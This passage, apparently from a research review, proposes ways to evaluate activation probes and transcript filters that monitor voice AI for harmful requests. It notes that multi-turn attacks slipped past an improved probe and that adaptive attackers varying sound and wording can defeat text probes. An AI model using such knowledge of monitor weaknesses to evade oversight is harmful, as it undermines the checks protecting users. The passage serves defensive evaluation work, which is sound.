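The most direct experiment would be to train a probe and set its alert threshold on written requests, then run it on people speaking the same requests. The developer could compare it with a probe trained on speech and with a text filter on the transcript. None of the defences above went through this test. If the probe catches no more than the transcript filter, it isn't making use of the sound, though it may still be worth having because it needs little compute.

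The recordings should come from real people of different ages and accents, speaking in different rooms. Most of the evaluations above use a synthetic voice to read written prompts. Kang and colleagues argue that such prompts barely test the risks specific to audio, because a filter on the transcript could handle these prompts. A probe could pass all of these tests and still fail to detect fear in a caller's voice when the words seem harmless.

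For monitoring voice AI, whole calls matter more than single requests. Spoken conversations are full of follow-ups and corrections, and even the improved Gemini probe missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns.

Adaptive attackers are the hardest test for probes, and text probes haven't reliably stopped them. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In speech, an attacker can vary the sound as well as the wording, so a probe's performance on text probably overstates how well it would work on speech.

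Evaluations also need to compare an intervention with the simplest responses to the same alert, such as a fixed refusal, a clarifying question or a handover to a person. If one of these prevents as much harm, there is little reason to alter the model's hidden states and risk damaging its other abilities. The case for steering is clearer when no such substitute exists, as when a model has to catch the first word of an interruption.
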